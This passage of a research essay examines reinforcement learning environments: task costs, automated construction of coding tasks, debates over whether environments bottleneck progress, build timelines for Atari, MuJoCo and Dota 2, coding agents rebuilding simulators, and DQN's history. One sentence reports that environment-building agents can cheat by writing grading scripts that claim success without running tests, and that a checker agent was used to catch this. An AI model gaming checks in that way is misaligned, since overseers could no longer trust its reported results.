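The website price comes from Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, and the others come from Barber and Denain's interviews. Kourabi and Patel also report that OpenAI has bought hundreds of website copies. If a copy supports 200 tasks, the cheaper copy adds $100 to the cost of each task and the Slack copy adds $1,500. A buyer who wants exclusive rights pays four to five times as much.

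Mercor's tasks cost between $50 and $10,000, and most of the cost of a difficult task is labor. Foody gives the example of an expert who earns $150 an hour and needs ten hours, so the labor costs $1,500 before Mercor adds its margin. For one legal environment, lawyers from large firms outlined a case based on their own work, including the messages and files it would involve. AI models helped write these documents, and Mercor loaded them into copies of Google's office programs.

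The laboratory also pays for computing each time a model trains on the task. The usual estimate, $2,400 per task, comes from Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*. All three worked at Mechanize, a startup that sold environments. They assumed that an attempt would soon take 500,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write, at $15 per million:

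- one attempt costs 0.5 × $15 = $7.50;
- a group of 64 attempts costs $480;
- using the task in five training runs costs $2,400.

This was a projection for about a year ahead, although others have since quoted it as current spending. At the 100,000 tokens that Erdil and colleagues considered typical in August 2025, the same calculation gives $480. The calculation also uses the price customers pay, which normally exceeds a laboratory's cost of running its own model.

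Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Redwood Research, estimated a cost of $10 to $1,000 for a hard software task in *Trust me bro, just one more RL scale up* (2025). A reader replied on Redwood's blog that this was 10 to 100 times too low, because a laboratory might make 10,000 attempts. Mercor used about $500,000 of computing to train GLM 4.7, a Chinese model, on 1,800 office tasks. That is $280 per task, which is within Greenblatt's range and a little over half of the $480 that Erdil and colleagues projected for a single run. Mercor reported that the model's score in corporate law rose from 4.7 to 26.6 percent.

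Laboratories still spend far more on computing than on environments. Barber and Denain cite a report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI is projected to spend around $19 billion on research computing in 2026.

### Building tasks automatically

Repair tasks are the easiest to produce in bulk, since GitHub holds the code, the reported problems and the fixes. SWE-Gym, published in December 2024, offered 2,400 tasks. Fu and colleagues compare it with later collections:

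| Collection | Repositories | Tasks | Origin of the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Gym | 11 | 2,400 | real pull requests |
| R2E-Gym (a subset) | 10 | 4,600 | synthetic |
| SWE-rebench | 3,500 | 21,300 | real pull requests |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 2,700 | 32,700 | real pull requests |
| OpenSWE | 12,800 | 45,300 | real pull requests |
| Scale-SWE | 5,200 | 100,000 | real pull requests |

Most pull requests can't become tasks. Some include no tests, and others depend on software that no longer installs. Kourabi and Patel report that SWE-rebench began with 450,000 pull requests and ended with 21,336 tasks, or 4.7 percent. A language model wrote the installation instructions, and a program checked each candidate by running its tests before and after the fix.

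SWE-smith avoids the low yield by installing a working repository and adding bugs to it. A language model inserts subtle errors or undoes an old fix, while simpler programs remove loops or swap the two branches of a condition. Any change that makes at least one existing test fail can become a task. One repository can supply many tasks, but the bugs may differ from those that programmers make.

For OpenSWE, Fu and colleagues divided the work among several AI agents. One explored the repository, one wrote the instructions for the container, and one wrote the grading script. Another read the results, sent back corrections, and looked for scripts that reported success without running the tests, because agents that build environments can cheat too. Running on 64 machines, the system turned about 572,000 pull requests into 45,320 environments in two weeks, a yield of 7.9 percent. Because the pull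 requests are independent, adding machines shortens the work almost in proportion.

Building the environments cost $891,000, or about $20 each. Fu and colleagues then spent $576,000 on having GLM-4.7 attempt each task four times and filtering the results. They kept successful attempts at tasks the model had solved once or twice, which left about 9,000 environments. Counting both stages, each remaining environment cost about $163, less than the cheapest tasks in the range Barber and Denain report.

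Other groups have automated different parts of the process. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the method to many programming languages and filters out unclear tasks without a person checking each one. In *MEnvAgent*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2026) save computation by adapting environments they have already built. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a laboratory's own system that produced more than 10,000 environments in nine languages.

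A task that passes automatic checks can still stop working later. When Fu and colleagues ran SWE-rebench on their own machines, about 12 percent of the tasks failed even with the developers' correct fix applied.

### How much the models gained

Fu and colleagues used the selected attempts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate recorded solutions. They tested the results on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of repair tasks. The table gives the percentage solved by two sizes of the model Qwen2.5:

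| Training tasks | 32 billion parameters | 72 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2 | 63.4 |
| OpenSWE | 62.4 | 66.0 |
| Both | 61.4 | 68.0 |

Better environments helped the smaller model much more than the larger one. OpenSWE also has more than twice as many tasks as SWE-rebench, so the comparison doesn't separate quality from quantity. Earlier models of about the same size scored 34.4 percent after training on R2E-Gym and 40.2 percent after training on SWE-smith, but their developers also used different training methods and tools.

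Math scores also rose, by 12 points on one test for the larger model. Fu and colleagues attribute the gain to the planning practice that debugging provides. But they compared the trained model with one that had never learned to follow instructions, so some of the gain may come from learning to answer questions.

All of these gains come from imitation. The same paper lists a more direct comparison for the effect of reinforcement learning. A 32-billion-parameter model from a project called SWE-Master went from 57.8 to 61.4 percent when its developers added reinforcement learning after imitation.

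### A shared hub

Most companies sell their environments under exclusive contracts, which leaves smaller groups with little to train on. Prime Intellect opened its Environments Hub in August 2025 to collect public environments. In the launch text, quoted by Kellogg (2025), it argued that without environments "RL is just an algorithm with nothing to act on." Prime Intellect has offered bounties for environments based on well-known benchmarks, textbook questions and small AI research problems. These environments share a lightweight software library and don't need Docker, the usual container software.

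The hub has much the same purpose as OpenAI Gym, but it also supports Prime Intellect's business. The company offers it together with computing power and training software, according to Sequoia Capital's *Building the GitHub for RL Environments*.

### Whether environments limit progress

Barber and Denain call creating environments and tasks a key bottleneck, because extra computing power is largely wasted without good tasks. They cite researcher Kevin Lu's argument that scaling up environments is one of the main challenges for continued progress. One founder they interviewed could sell more tasks but couldn't produce them fast enough at the required quality. Finding experts was less of a problem than managing them and checking their work, including whether they had secretly used a language model to do it.

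Erdil and colleagues argue that a laboratory that spends $2,400 on computing for a task gains little by saving money on the task itself, which costs $100, because the value of the computing depends on the quality of the task. In August 2025 they predicted that laboratories would pay a few thousand dollars per task within a year and move away from cheap, automatically generated tasks.

That prediction has come only partly true. Foody mentions customers who pay $2,000 per task and says some laboratories might buy 50,000 tasks a month. But *GLM-5* and OpenSWE show that automatic construction has grown too. Mechanize itself had suggested, in *The upcoming GPT-3 moment for RL*, getting tasks in bulk by having models rebuild existing programs from detailed specifications.

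Greenblatt agrees that environments matter but doubts that better ones will push progress above its existing trend, because that trend already consists of many hard-won improvements, each of which looks like a breakthrough to the people working on it. He thinks better environments probably drove a substantial part of the progress in late 2024 and 2025, so further improvement may be needed just to stay on trend.

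Greenblatt argued that a jump would require environments to be a much better investment than the alternatives, and saw little public evidence that they were. Laboratories might have neglected environments until recently, leaving most of the benefit still to come, but Greenblatt replied that the people and money would come from other work that was nearly as useful.

Another objection is that AI systems might soon build their own environments, which would train better systems that build better environments. Greenblatt expected this effect to grow gradually, since models can help people build mediocre environments long before they can build excellent ones alone. In September 2025, Greenblatt thought models would still struggle to do most of the work themselves, and guessed that this might change in about three years.

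By August 2026, Greenblatt rated AI systems higher at making environments. Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Ryan Greenblatt* quotes him calling them "pretty good" at it once someone has told them what to make. He credited the improvement since 2024 mainly to this AI labor and a better understanding of which environments to build, and said that removing the last two doublings of human expert data would not have made a huge difference.

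Dwarkesh Patel disagreed, arguing that coding models improved so much because human experts had put their judgment into environments and example solutions. Patel cited the price Google was reportedly paying for Mechanize as evidence. Greenblatt answered that laboratories spend perhaps 10 to 20 times as much on computing as on data. Patel replied that the economy would stop without oil, even though oil makes up only about 1.5 percent of it.

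An input can be important even if it accounts for a small share of spending, as the oil example shows. But a high price for one company doesn't show that human experts made the difference. Dina's *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup* (2026) reports that the deal under discussion between Google and Mechanize was worth more than $1.5 billion. According to iFeng's *谷歌可能以超15亿美元价格收购AI编码代理公司Mechanize* (2026), it would include hiring staff and licensing technology, so the price would cover more than a stock of tasks. The same article lists Dwarkesh Patel among Mechanize's investors. Google had completed the deal by September 12, according to Sina's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026).

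Greenblatt suggested a more direct test of the question, in which one team would train a model with current methods and very few human experts, and another would use 2024 methods and many experts. Greenblatt expects the first team to do quite well. Dwarkesh Patel and a student, Jerry Han, are running a related experiment that combines training data and algorithms from different years between 2019 and 2026. This experiment may not answer the question about experts, though, because general training text has, in Greenblatt's view, improved mostly through better filtering.

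Greenblatt and Patel also disagree about how far skills transfer. In *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, Dwarkesh Patel describes the labs' bet that practicing on millions of gradable tasks will produce general problem-solving ability. Greenblatt expects varied environments to teach models how to pick up an unfamiliar job quickly, so that nobody has to build an environment for every profession. Patel doubts that this extends to work such as running a company or persuading a president. If he is right, developers will need new environments or real experience for each of these fields, many of which have no test suite to grade the work.

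## How the building work compared with the design of algorithms

The environments behind the best-known results took about two months to two years to become usable, and most ran on an engine someone else had already written. The table compares six of these environments. A blank cell means the developers' accounts don't include the information.

| Environment | Work begun | First usable version | Public release | Landmark result | People named | Engine | Outside permission needed |
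|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE | | 2010 | by June 2011 | DQN, December 2013 | 4 authors | inherited | no |
| MuJoCo | about 2010 | by October 2012 | July 2015 | TRPO, February 2015 | 3 authors | written | no |
| Gym | | | April 2016 | PPO, 2017 | 7 authors | mostly inherited | only a MuJoCo license, for some tasks |
| Universe | | | December 2016 | none | 31 credited | inherited | yes, for many games |
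| StarCraft II | before November 2016 | | August 2017 | AlphaStar, December 2018 | 25 authors | inherited | yes, from Blizzard |
| Dota 2 | December 2016 | about March 1, 2017 | | OpenAI Five, April 2019 | 25 authors | inherited | no |

Writing an engine took much longer than connecting a learning program to an existing one. Todorov's group had worked on MuJoCo for about two years when it presented the engine, and Buro's group needed about three years to build its own strategy game. OpenAI started with a finished game, and two people had a program learning in it after about two months.

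The number of people is the least reliable column. Four people wrote the ALE paper, but Naddaf wrote the first version of the environment alone. The Dota 2 paper lists 25 authors but doesn't show how much work went into the environment alone. Acknowledgements list more helpers, but not how much they did. Berner and colleagues thank staff at Valve, Google and Microsoft, along with all 39,356 people who played against the agent online.

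A code repository records the date of every change, but converting those dates into hours of work takes guesswork. In *A Differentiable Atari VCS*, Maier, Bayer and Krauss (2026) estimated the hours spent on two Atari emulators that coding agents had largely written. They treated any gap of more than three hours between changes as a break and arrived at 137 hours. A two-hour cutoff would have given 106 hours, and a four-hour cutoff 162. A repository also doesn't record work such as negotiating with a game company.

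### Where the calendar time went

The calendar time in these projects went into writing and debugging code, waiting for other organizations and for machines, and finding faults that appeared only after agents had trained.

Code was the main obstacle early in the Dota 2 project. An agent was learning by March 2017, but Brockman did not consider the connection to the game stable until July. Faster programmers, or more of them, can shorten this kind of work.

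Better algorithms would not have helped researchers who were waiting for the StarCraft II interface. Blizzard considered releasing it in the first quarter of 2017 but released it in August. Nobody else could have built the Linux version, because only Blizzard had the source code.

Once OpenAI had finished its Dota 2 environment, computing time limited how quickly it could train an agent. Rerun, which OpenAI trained from scratch in that environment, still took two months. More hardware shortens such a run, but less than proportionally. Berner and colleagues found that using eight times as much data per update made early training only about 2.5 times faster. They estimate that Rerun would have taken five months or more with the smaller amount.

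One bug in OpenAI's reward code heavily penalized agents for reaching level 25, and it was discovered late. An untrained agent rarely gets that far, so a short test of the environment would probably have missed the bug.

Several of these delays could affect the same project at once. OpenAI Five's main run, for example, spent only 180 of its 296 days training. The agent's count of training iterations rose by about 32,000 between August 26 and September 27, 2018, but by only about 9,000 between January 23 and April 5, 2019, a period more than twice as long. Iterations may have become slower as the team used more data per update, but the team probably also discarded a good deal of training.

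### Which steps had to wait

Dota 2 has the best-documented sequence of steps. The steps in each row of the table could start only after those in the row above were done, but steps within a row could run in parallel.

| Steps that could run side by side | Period |
|---|---|
| Connect the game to Python; write a scripted bot; build the large-scale training system | December 2016 to March 2017 for the first usable version |
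| Train a one-hero agent; improve the connection | March to August 2017 |
| Extend the environment to five heroes; enlarge the training system | August 2017 to June 2018 |
| Train OpenAI Five; add items and observations; adapt to new versions of the game | June 2018 to April 2019 |
| Play the world champions | April 13, 2019 |

The order was stricter for some steps than for others. OpenAI could probably have started on the five-hero environment before its one-hero agent played on stage, because the code for more heroes did not depend on that match. Even within the first row, Brockman needed the scripted bot to find out which functions the connection had to support.

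Training and building had to overlap in the fourth row because the team needed a strong agent to test parts of the environment. Valve also changed the game during this time, and the agent had to play the current version to compete with people. Three of the 15 dates in Berner and colleagues' list of major changes are for new versions of Dota 2.

### What a faster programmer would change

Suppose a programmer becomes ten times faster, and a share w of a project's time is waiting that programming can't shorten. If the waiting and the programming never overlap, the project takes

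new time = old time × (w + (1 − w) / 10).

This is a form of Amdahl's law, which gives a program's overall speedup when only part of it runs faster. The table applies the law to an invented project that originally took 40 weeks.

| Share spent waiting | Waiting | Programming after the speedup | New total | Overall speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 weeks | 4 weeks | 4 weeks | 10 times |
| 25% | 10 weeks | 3 weeks | 13 weeks | 3.1 times |
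| 50% | 20 weeks | 2 weeks | 22 weeks | 1.8 times |
| 75% | 30 weeks | 1 week | 31 weeks | 1.3 times |

If half the time is spent waiting, even instant programming would only halve the total. Faster programming saves less calendar time when people can program while they wait, as OpenAI's team did during the long training run, because some of the programming already overlaps with the training.

### How long the algorithms took

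The time spent on the algorithms is harder to determine. The papers on DQN, TRPO and PPO describe the training runs but don't report when the researchers began work. Earlier publications do show how old the main ideas were. Watkins and Dayan published a paper on Q-learning in 1992, 21 years before DQN. The natural policy gradient, the method most similar to TRPO among those it was tested against, dates from 2002, 13 years before TRPO. PPO followed TRPO by a little over two years. Nobody worked on these improvements throughout those gaps, so the gaps are a poor measure of person-time.

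Pachocki built the first learning agent for Dota 2 in one or two weeks, and Sidor estimated that the machine learning science in the project's first year took perhaps a few person-weeks. OpenAI didn't have to invent an algorithm for the project. According to Berner and colleagues, the team considered other policy gradient methods, Q-learning and evolutionary strategies, and chose PPO because it was the first to show progress.

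The algorithms are short. CleanRL, a library that keeps each algorithm in a single file, implements PPO for Atari in a few hundred lines. Xitari, the version of the Atari emulator that DeepMind used for DQN, has about 46,000 lines by Maier and colleagues' count, but researchers inherited most of them. The task-specific code for MuJoCo's half-cheetah is only 245 lines, because the physics engine handles the simulation. Measured in lines of code, connecting to an existing engine can be as small a job as writing the algorithm.

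Most of the calendar time spent on an algorithm goes into testing whether it works and finding which settings it needs. A researcher can train with many settings at once but has to see the results before choosing the next batch. If each training run takes 9.5 days, as DQN's did on one Atari game, ten successive batches take 95 days no matter how many machines are available.

Researchers shorten the rounds by running smaller experiments. Berner and colleagues compared settings in runs of about a week, at an eighth of Rerun's scale, and still left many details of their system untested because of the cost. The best setting after a week also may not be the best after two months. Castro cites an experiment in which the ranking of algorithms depended strongly on how long they trained.

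Changing a line of PPO takes a minute, but measuring the effect can take days, so a faster programmer runs into the same limit with algorithms as with environments.

### Ideas and engineering

Building environments and designing algorithms both required engineering and new ideas. MuJoCo depended on a new way to compute contact forces, which was itself a research result. The algorithms turned out to depend heavily on details of their code that do not appear in their equations.

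In 2018 Henderson and colleagues showed how sensitive deep reinforcement learning was to the shape of the network, the scale of the rewards and the choice of implementation. In 2020 Engstrom and colleagues compared PPO with TRPO and traced most of PPO's advantage to small additions in its code, such as rescaling the rewards, rather than to clipping. In the PPO paper's own test, training failed without any limit on policy changes. The two results are compatible because TRPO also limits policy changes.

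Castro gives further examples. DQN improved significantly when researchers replaced its optimizer, the routine that adjusts a network's weights, with a newer one. The developers of an algorithm called SimPLe reported that it beat Rainbow on Atari 100k, but other researchers then got much better results from Rainbow by tuning it properly. SimPLe's reported lead therefore came from Rainbow's settings rather than from SimPLe's ideas.

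Later work found that implementations of the same algorithm can perform very differently even with the same settings. In *On the Mistaken Assumption of Interchangeable Deep Reinforcement Learning Implementations*, Hundal, Xiao and colleagues (2025) took PPO from five well-known libraries and trained each version on 56 Atari games, five times per game, using the same published settings. They counted a run as superhuman if it outscored a professional human tester. Half of the runs with Baselines, Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL were superhuman, compared with fewer than 15 percent of those with RLlib and Tianshou.

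The weak results probably come from serious bugs, so Hundal and colleagues looked for subtler causes among the three good implementations, which still differed significantly in nine games. They suspected three differences in the code. Two were in how the programs handle gradients, which are used to adjust the network's weights, and removing those two differences had no effect.

The third was the time limit on an episode. Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL used Gymnasium, which ends a game after 108,000 frames, or 30 minutes of play. Baselines used the older Gym, which allowed longer games. The table shows the average scores in the three games where setting the same limit removed the significant difference.

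| Game | Stable-Baselines3 | CleanRL | Baselines, original limit | Baselines, same limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | 881,192 | 946,388 | 2,088,141 | 848,218 |
| Double Dunk | −2.7 | −3.4 | −13.4 | −3.0 |
| Tennis | −4.2 | −4.2 | −14.2 | −3.9 |

In Atlantis, Baselines would have looked more than twice as good as its rivals because of a default setting in the environment library. The differences in the other six games remain unexplained.

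The project used about 10,000 GPU hours. Hundal and colleagues had eight GPUs, so the computing alone would have taken 52 days running nonstop. They also repeated an earlier study of DDPG settings, using a different implementation of the algorithm, and two of the three conclusions they checked changed. In a literature search, they found 23 papers that assumed implementations were interchangeable.

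The time limit in Atlantis belongs to the task layer, but anyone comparing the five libraries would have taken it for a difference between versions of PPO. Castro describes other settings that are hard to assign to either the task or the algorithm. In Phoenix, several joystick positions have the same effect, so most libraries offer the agent 8 actions instead of 18. This changes DQN's scores, although the game and the learning rule stay the same. DQN's reward clipping is also hard to assign, because it helps the network learn but changes the task.

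### Coding agents that build simulators

Coding agents can now do much of the programming that environments require. The most exact test of this so far is Maier and colleagues' reconstruction of the Atari console. They wanted an emulator they could compute gradients through, so that they could study methods for explaining AI systems. Coding agents, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, independently wrote one version in Julia and another in JAX, totaling about 18,700 lines.

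The agents used three automatic tests to guide the work. One compared each new emulator with Xitari after every processor instruction, another compared the two new emulators with each other, and a third compared every pixel on the screen. The agents carried out 71 bug investigations, and the hardest errors involved timing, such as exactly when the graphics chip draws an object. In the end, both emulators matched Xitari's memory and screen exactly in all 64 games. Each comparison used one fixed series of actions per game, so errors could remain in situations those actions never reached.

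The tests exposed a fault in Xitari. One game reads uninitialized memory as a source of random numbers, and Xitari filled that memory based on the time of day even when the user had asked for a repeatable run.

The work took about 137 active hours spread over 29 days. About 80 percent of the calendar time was idle, mostly because of travel without reliable internet. Maier and colleagues contrast this with the many person-years behind Xitari and the older emulator it came from. The comparison is loose because the original also produces sound and supports more cartridges, and its developers had no finished emulator to check their work against. Naddaf, by contrast, modified an existing emulator instead of writing one.

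Other agents have rebuilt environments for a few dollars. In *Automatic Generation of High-Performance RL Environments*, Karten, Appapogu and Jin (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash, one of Google's cheaper models, to produce fast versions of five environments. People wrote the prompts and designed the tests, and the agent wrote all the environment code.

| Environment | Cost of the agent | Gain in speed |
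|---|---|---|
| Pong | $0.05 | 42 times faster training |
| Game Boy emulator | $0.43 | 1.5 times faster training |
| Half-cheetah | $3.26 | about equal to Google's GPU version of MuJoCo |
| Pokémon card game | $4.98 | 6.6 times faster training |
| Pokémon battles | about $6 | 22,000 times faster training |

These prices exclude the researchers' time. The $6 figure is also extrapolated from a logged part of the work that covered 5 of about 30 modules. The largest speedup is due in large part to a slow baseline, a server for playing Pokémon online that ran at only 681 steps per second during training.

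Karten and colleagues checked the new environments at four levels. They tested individual components, then combinations of them, and then whole episodes with the same actions in the old and new versions. Finally, they trained agents in each version and tested them in the other.

The small tests mattered most for physics. When the agent could compare only whole episodes of half-cheetah, it made 42 attempts in 35 minutes and still failed. Those comparisons showed that the body moved wrongly but didn't identify specific errors, such as a Coriolis force with the wrong sign. With all the levels of testing, the agent succeeded in five attempts, for $0.82. For the card game, tests caught an early version that used the rules of a different game.

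The evidence that the old and new versions are equivalent is strong for Pong and the Pokémon battles, where agents scored almost the same in both. It is weaker for half-cheetah, where agents trained in the new version averaged 1,026 points and those trained in the reference version averaged 1,133. The 107-point difference exceeds the 100-point margin Karten and colleagues had chosen, although they list the two versions as equivalent. Scores also varied by more than 500 points between training runs, so the test could not detect small errors in the physics.

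Coding agents still write correct simulations more reliably than fast ones. *GPUPhysBench* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 50 tasks in simulating fluids, soft bodies and grains on a GPU. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol each solved all 50 correctly on the first attempt, in a median of 16 and 18 minutes respectively. But Claude's programs ran at least 90 percent as fast as expert code in only 11 tasks, and GPT's in only 8. Neither model's programs were more than 5 percent faster than the experts' in any task.

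Compared with the experts' code, Claude's programs were slowest on problems that require solving one large system of equations for the whole simulation, such as finding the pressure throughout a fluid. GPT's were slowest at detecting collisions, and in one such task its program ran at less than 1 percent of expert speed. Claude did better when Sun and colleagues raised the time limit by half, coming within 10 percent of expert speed or exceeding it in 17 tasks.

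Every prompt specified the equations and the numerical method, so the agents did not have to work these out themselves, as Todorov's group had done for contact. In most of Karten and colleagues' cases, and in Maier and colleagues' project, the agents also had a working program to copy and compare against. The card game is a partial exception, because the agent started from rules published on the web. A new environment has no older version to compare against, so its faults may still appear only after agents have trained in it.

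Rebuilding games by hand is still slow. Delfosse and colleagues rewrote more than 45 Atari games for *JAXtari*, with help from students in a practical course, and say this took far more labor than building on an existing emulator. They used language models mainly to check the code. One model wrote a specification from the game's manual and ALE's documentation, another looked for differences between the specification and the code, and people then played the old and new versions side by side. The rebuilt games are close to the originals but not identical. *Octax* avoids rewriting each game by emulating the CHIP-8, a simple virtual machine from the 1970s, so that its existing game files can run on a GPU.

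Coding agents can also reduce the time spent waiting for machines. Karten and colleagues cite estimates that simulation takes up 50 to 90 percent of typical reinforcement learning training time. In their fast single-agent environments, simulation took at most 4 percent when the agent's network had 200 million parameters. Making those simulators even faster would save almost no time, because nearly all the remaining time goes into running and training the network.

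## Did the results wait for the environments?

A result waited for its environment if it would have come later without the environment and sooner if the environment had been built earlier. How long the environments took to build isn't enough to show whether they delayed the results.

The first part is nearly always true, because an agent can't learn Seaquest without some way to play Seaquest. The second part can fail even when the first holds. Suppose a result needs an environment, a method and enough computing power, which become available in years E, M and C, and a team then needs w years to put them together. The result arrives in year

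T = max(E, M, C) + w.

In a hypothetical case, the environment is ready in 2010, the method in 2011 and the computing power in 2012. The result comes one year (w) after the last of these, in 2013. If the environment had not been ready until 2014, the result would have come in 2015, but an environment ready in 2005 would not have made the result any earlier.

The formula treats the three dates as independent, but they often aren't. DeepMind developed DQN by testing it on Atari games, so an earlier environment might have led to an earlier method.

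### The argument from lags

Alexander Wissner-Gross argued in 2016 that a lack of data had held back artificial intelligence more than a lack of algorithms had. His short essay for the website Edge, *Datasets Over Algorithms*, compares the ages of the key algorithm and the key dataset behind each of six well-publicized advances.

| Advance | Year | Age of algorithm (years) | Age of dataset (years) |
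|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition of spontaneous speech | 1994 | 10 | 3 |
| Deep Blue beats Garry Kasparov at chess | 1997 | 14 | 6 |
| Google's Arabic and Chinese translation | 2005 | 17 | 0 |
| Watson wins the quiz show *Jeopardy!* | 2011 | 20 | 1 |
| GoogLeNet classifies objects in pictures | 2014 | 25 | 4 |
| DQN plays Atari games | 2015 | 23 | 2 |
| Average | | 18.2 | 2.7 |

Wissner-Gross concluded that datasets "might have been limiting factors". He suggested that the algorithms for the next breakthroughs might already be published, and that producing good datasets might speed up progress tenfold.

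The choice of dates favors this conclusion. Wissner-Gross dates each algorithm from an early ancestor, though five of the six systems used what he calls a "variant" of it, and he tends to date the data from the latest version. Watson's documents came from Wikipedia and similar sources, and the one-year figure counts from their last update. Google gathered its translation data in the same year as the result, so the age of zero may only mean that Google could get the data when it wanted.

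The comparison leaves out hardware, apart from a remark that old algorithms need optimizing for the machines of the day. Any breakthrough that runs on new computers would also come soon after the hardware it used.

Comparing several algorithms on the same problem is more informative than comparing dates. The Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Data Is Unreasonably Effective, and There Is Plenty of It to Explore* gives an example from the computer vision researcher Alexei Efros, in which three face-detection algorithms from around 2001 performed about equally well. Efros credits their success to training data that included pictures without faces. This supports Wissner-Gross's claim about data, but it doesn't directly support the same claim about environments, because there the agent produces its own data.

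### Recomputing the Atari lag

Wissner-Gross counts two years from the 2013 journal paper on ALE to DeepMind's 2015 paper in *Nature*. But Naddaf had a usable environment in 2010, and the first DQN results came out in December 2013. The choice of algorithm matters even more than the choice of dates.

| Starting point | Year | Years to the 2013 preprint | Years to the 2015 paper |
|---|---|---|---|
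| Atari 2600 console | 1977 | 36 | 38 |
| Q-learning | 1992 | 21 | 23 |
| Neural fitted Q-iteration, a close relative of DQN | 2005 | 8 | 10 |
| Naddaf's environment | 2010 | 3 | 5 |
| ALE preprint | 2012 | 1 | 3 |
| Fast convolution code for GPUs | 2012 | 1 | 3 |
| ALE journal paper | 2013 | 0 | 2 |
| DQN itself | 2013 | 0 | 2 |

Counting from Q-learning and the ALE journal paper gives Wissner-Gross's lags of 23 years for the algorithm and two for the environment. For the 2013 result, the lags are one year for the algorithm and three for the environment if we count from the convolution code and Naddaf's thesis, which makes the environment older. The algorithm's lag is about zero if we count from the first version that could learn Atari from pixels, because that version was DQN.

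The lags therefore can't show whether the Atari results waited for the environment. It is more useful to ask whether the parts of the method were already available, whether older methods succeeded once the environment existed, and whether other environments went unused until a method appeared.

### The age of DQN's parts

Most of the ideas in DQN were old. *Human-level control through deep reinforcement learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues, 2015) cites Watkins and Dayan's 1992 paper for Q-learning and a 1998 paper for convolutional networks, whose forerunner, the neocognitron, dates from 1980. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) traces experience replay to Lin in 1992. According to *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Lin had also combined Q-learning, replay and a small neural network, but the network received a short description of the situation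 instead of a picture.

The earlier method most similar to DQN is neural fitted Q-iteration, which Martin Riedmiller published in 2005. It collects a set of transitions, computes a target value for each with the current network, trains on the whole set until the network fits those targets, and then computes new targets. DQN's target network also serves to hold the targets still during training. In 2010 Lange and Riedmiller used the method for control tasks with only visual input, after training a separate network to compress each picture into a few numbers. Riedmiller later coauthored both DQN papers.

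By 2010, when Naddaf finished his thesis, researchers had published nearly every idea in DQN. According to course slides from Brown University (2024), little changed between TD-Gammon, a backgammon program from the early 1990s, and DQN.

However, the older method did not scale. Each iteration trains on all the stored data, and Mnih and colleagues explain that the method needs hundreds of iterations, each starting with a new network. One pass through a million transitions processes as many examples as 31,250 DQN updates, which use 32 each. DQN introduced a way to train a large network stably with small updates that need little computation.

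Attempts to repeat TD-Gammon's success in chess, Go and checkers went less well, and many researchers came to believe that its approach worked only in backgammon. In 1997 Tsitsiklis and Van Roy showed that temporal-difference learning, the method TD-Gammon used, can diverge when a neural network estimates the values, meaning that the estimates grow without limit.

A small example shows how divergence can happen. Suppose the program values one situation at w and a second at 2w. The first always leads to the second, the second ends the episode, and all rewards are 0, so the correct w is 0. With γ = 0.99, the target for the first situation is 0.99 × 2w = 1.98w. If w starts at 1, the program moves it toward 1.98. Once w reaches 1.98, the target is 3.92, and it keeps rising as w does. Training on the second situation would pull w back down, but if the program rarely trains on it, w may keep growing.

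Most researchers then turned to linear methods, which had better guarantees. The 2013 paper cites the recent success of deep networks in vision and speech as a reason to try again. All the parts were already in print, but they didn't quite amount to a method ready to run, and some of the delay came from a reasonable judgment that combining them wouldn't work.

### Cheap graphics chips as a rival explanation

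"Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning" asks whether "two decades of hardware improvements", together with modern networks and algorithms, could take TD-Gammon's approach further. DeepMind's program, DQN, also used GPU code from a 2012 image-recognition project. DQN crops the Atari screen to 84 by 84 pixels because that code accepted only square images.

DQN ran much faster on a GPU. In *State of the Art Control of Atari Games Using Shallow Reinforcement Learning*, Liang, Machado and colleagues (2015) report that it ran at about 20 frames a second on an ordinary desktop processor, a third of the console's speed. They cite about 330 frames a second for a GPU.

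| Training per game | Desktop processor | GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million frames, as in 2013 | 5.8 days | 8.4 hours |
| 200 million frames, as in 2015 | 116 days | 7 days |

The 2013 network was smaller, so its actual times were probably shorter. A patient team could have produced the seven-game result without GPUs. The 49-game result would have taken about 15 years of processor time, not counting the experiments needed to find settings that worked. Ten rounds of experiments at the 2013 length would take 58 days on the processor and three and a half days on the GPU.

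The GPU code appeared about a year before DQN, and Naddaf's environment appeared three years before it. If a short lag suggests which part had been missing, the hardware and its software are at least as likely as the environment to have been that part.

### An older learning rule on the same games

Liang and colleagues asked how much of DQN's success a simpler program could match. They used a 1994 version of Sarsa, the algorithm behind the first ALE scores, but changed its hand-designed features in three steps.

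1. The earlier features recorded which colors appeared in each block of the screen. The new ones also recorded relative positions, such as a yellow pixel three blocks below a red one, wherever on the screen the pair appeared.
2. A second set compared the current screen with the one five frames earlier, which let the program detect movement.
3. Finally, the program grouped neighboring pixels of the same color into blobs and used the blobs' positions in place of single pixels. This allows for about 115 million features, most of which never occur.

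The table shows average scores. Earlier linear agents had trained for 5,000 episodes and the new ones for 200 million frames.

| Game | Best earlier linear agent | Relative positions | With movement | With blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 987 | 8,194 | 8,929 | 4,401 |
| Breakout | 5 | 7 | 15 | 47 |
| Enduro | 129 | 35 | 208 | 257 |
| Pong | −19 | 11 | 19 | 20 |
| Q\*bert | 614 | 3,648 | 3,609 | 6,947 |
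| Seaquest | 665 | 1,366 | 1,637 | 1,664 |
| Space Invaders | 250 | 505 | 583 | 723 |

More practice explains only part of the improvement. In a separate test with the original 5,000 episodes, relative positions alone beat all four earlier sets of screen features in 41 of 53 games.

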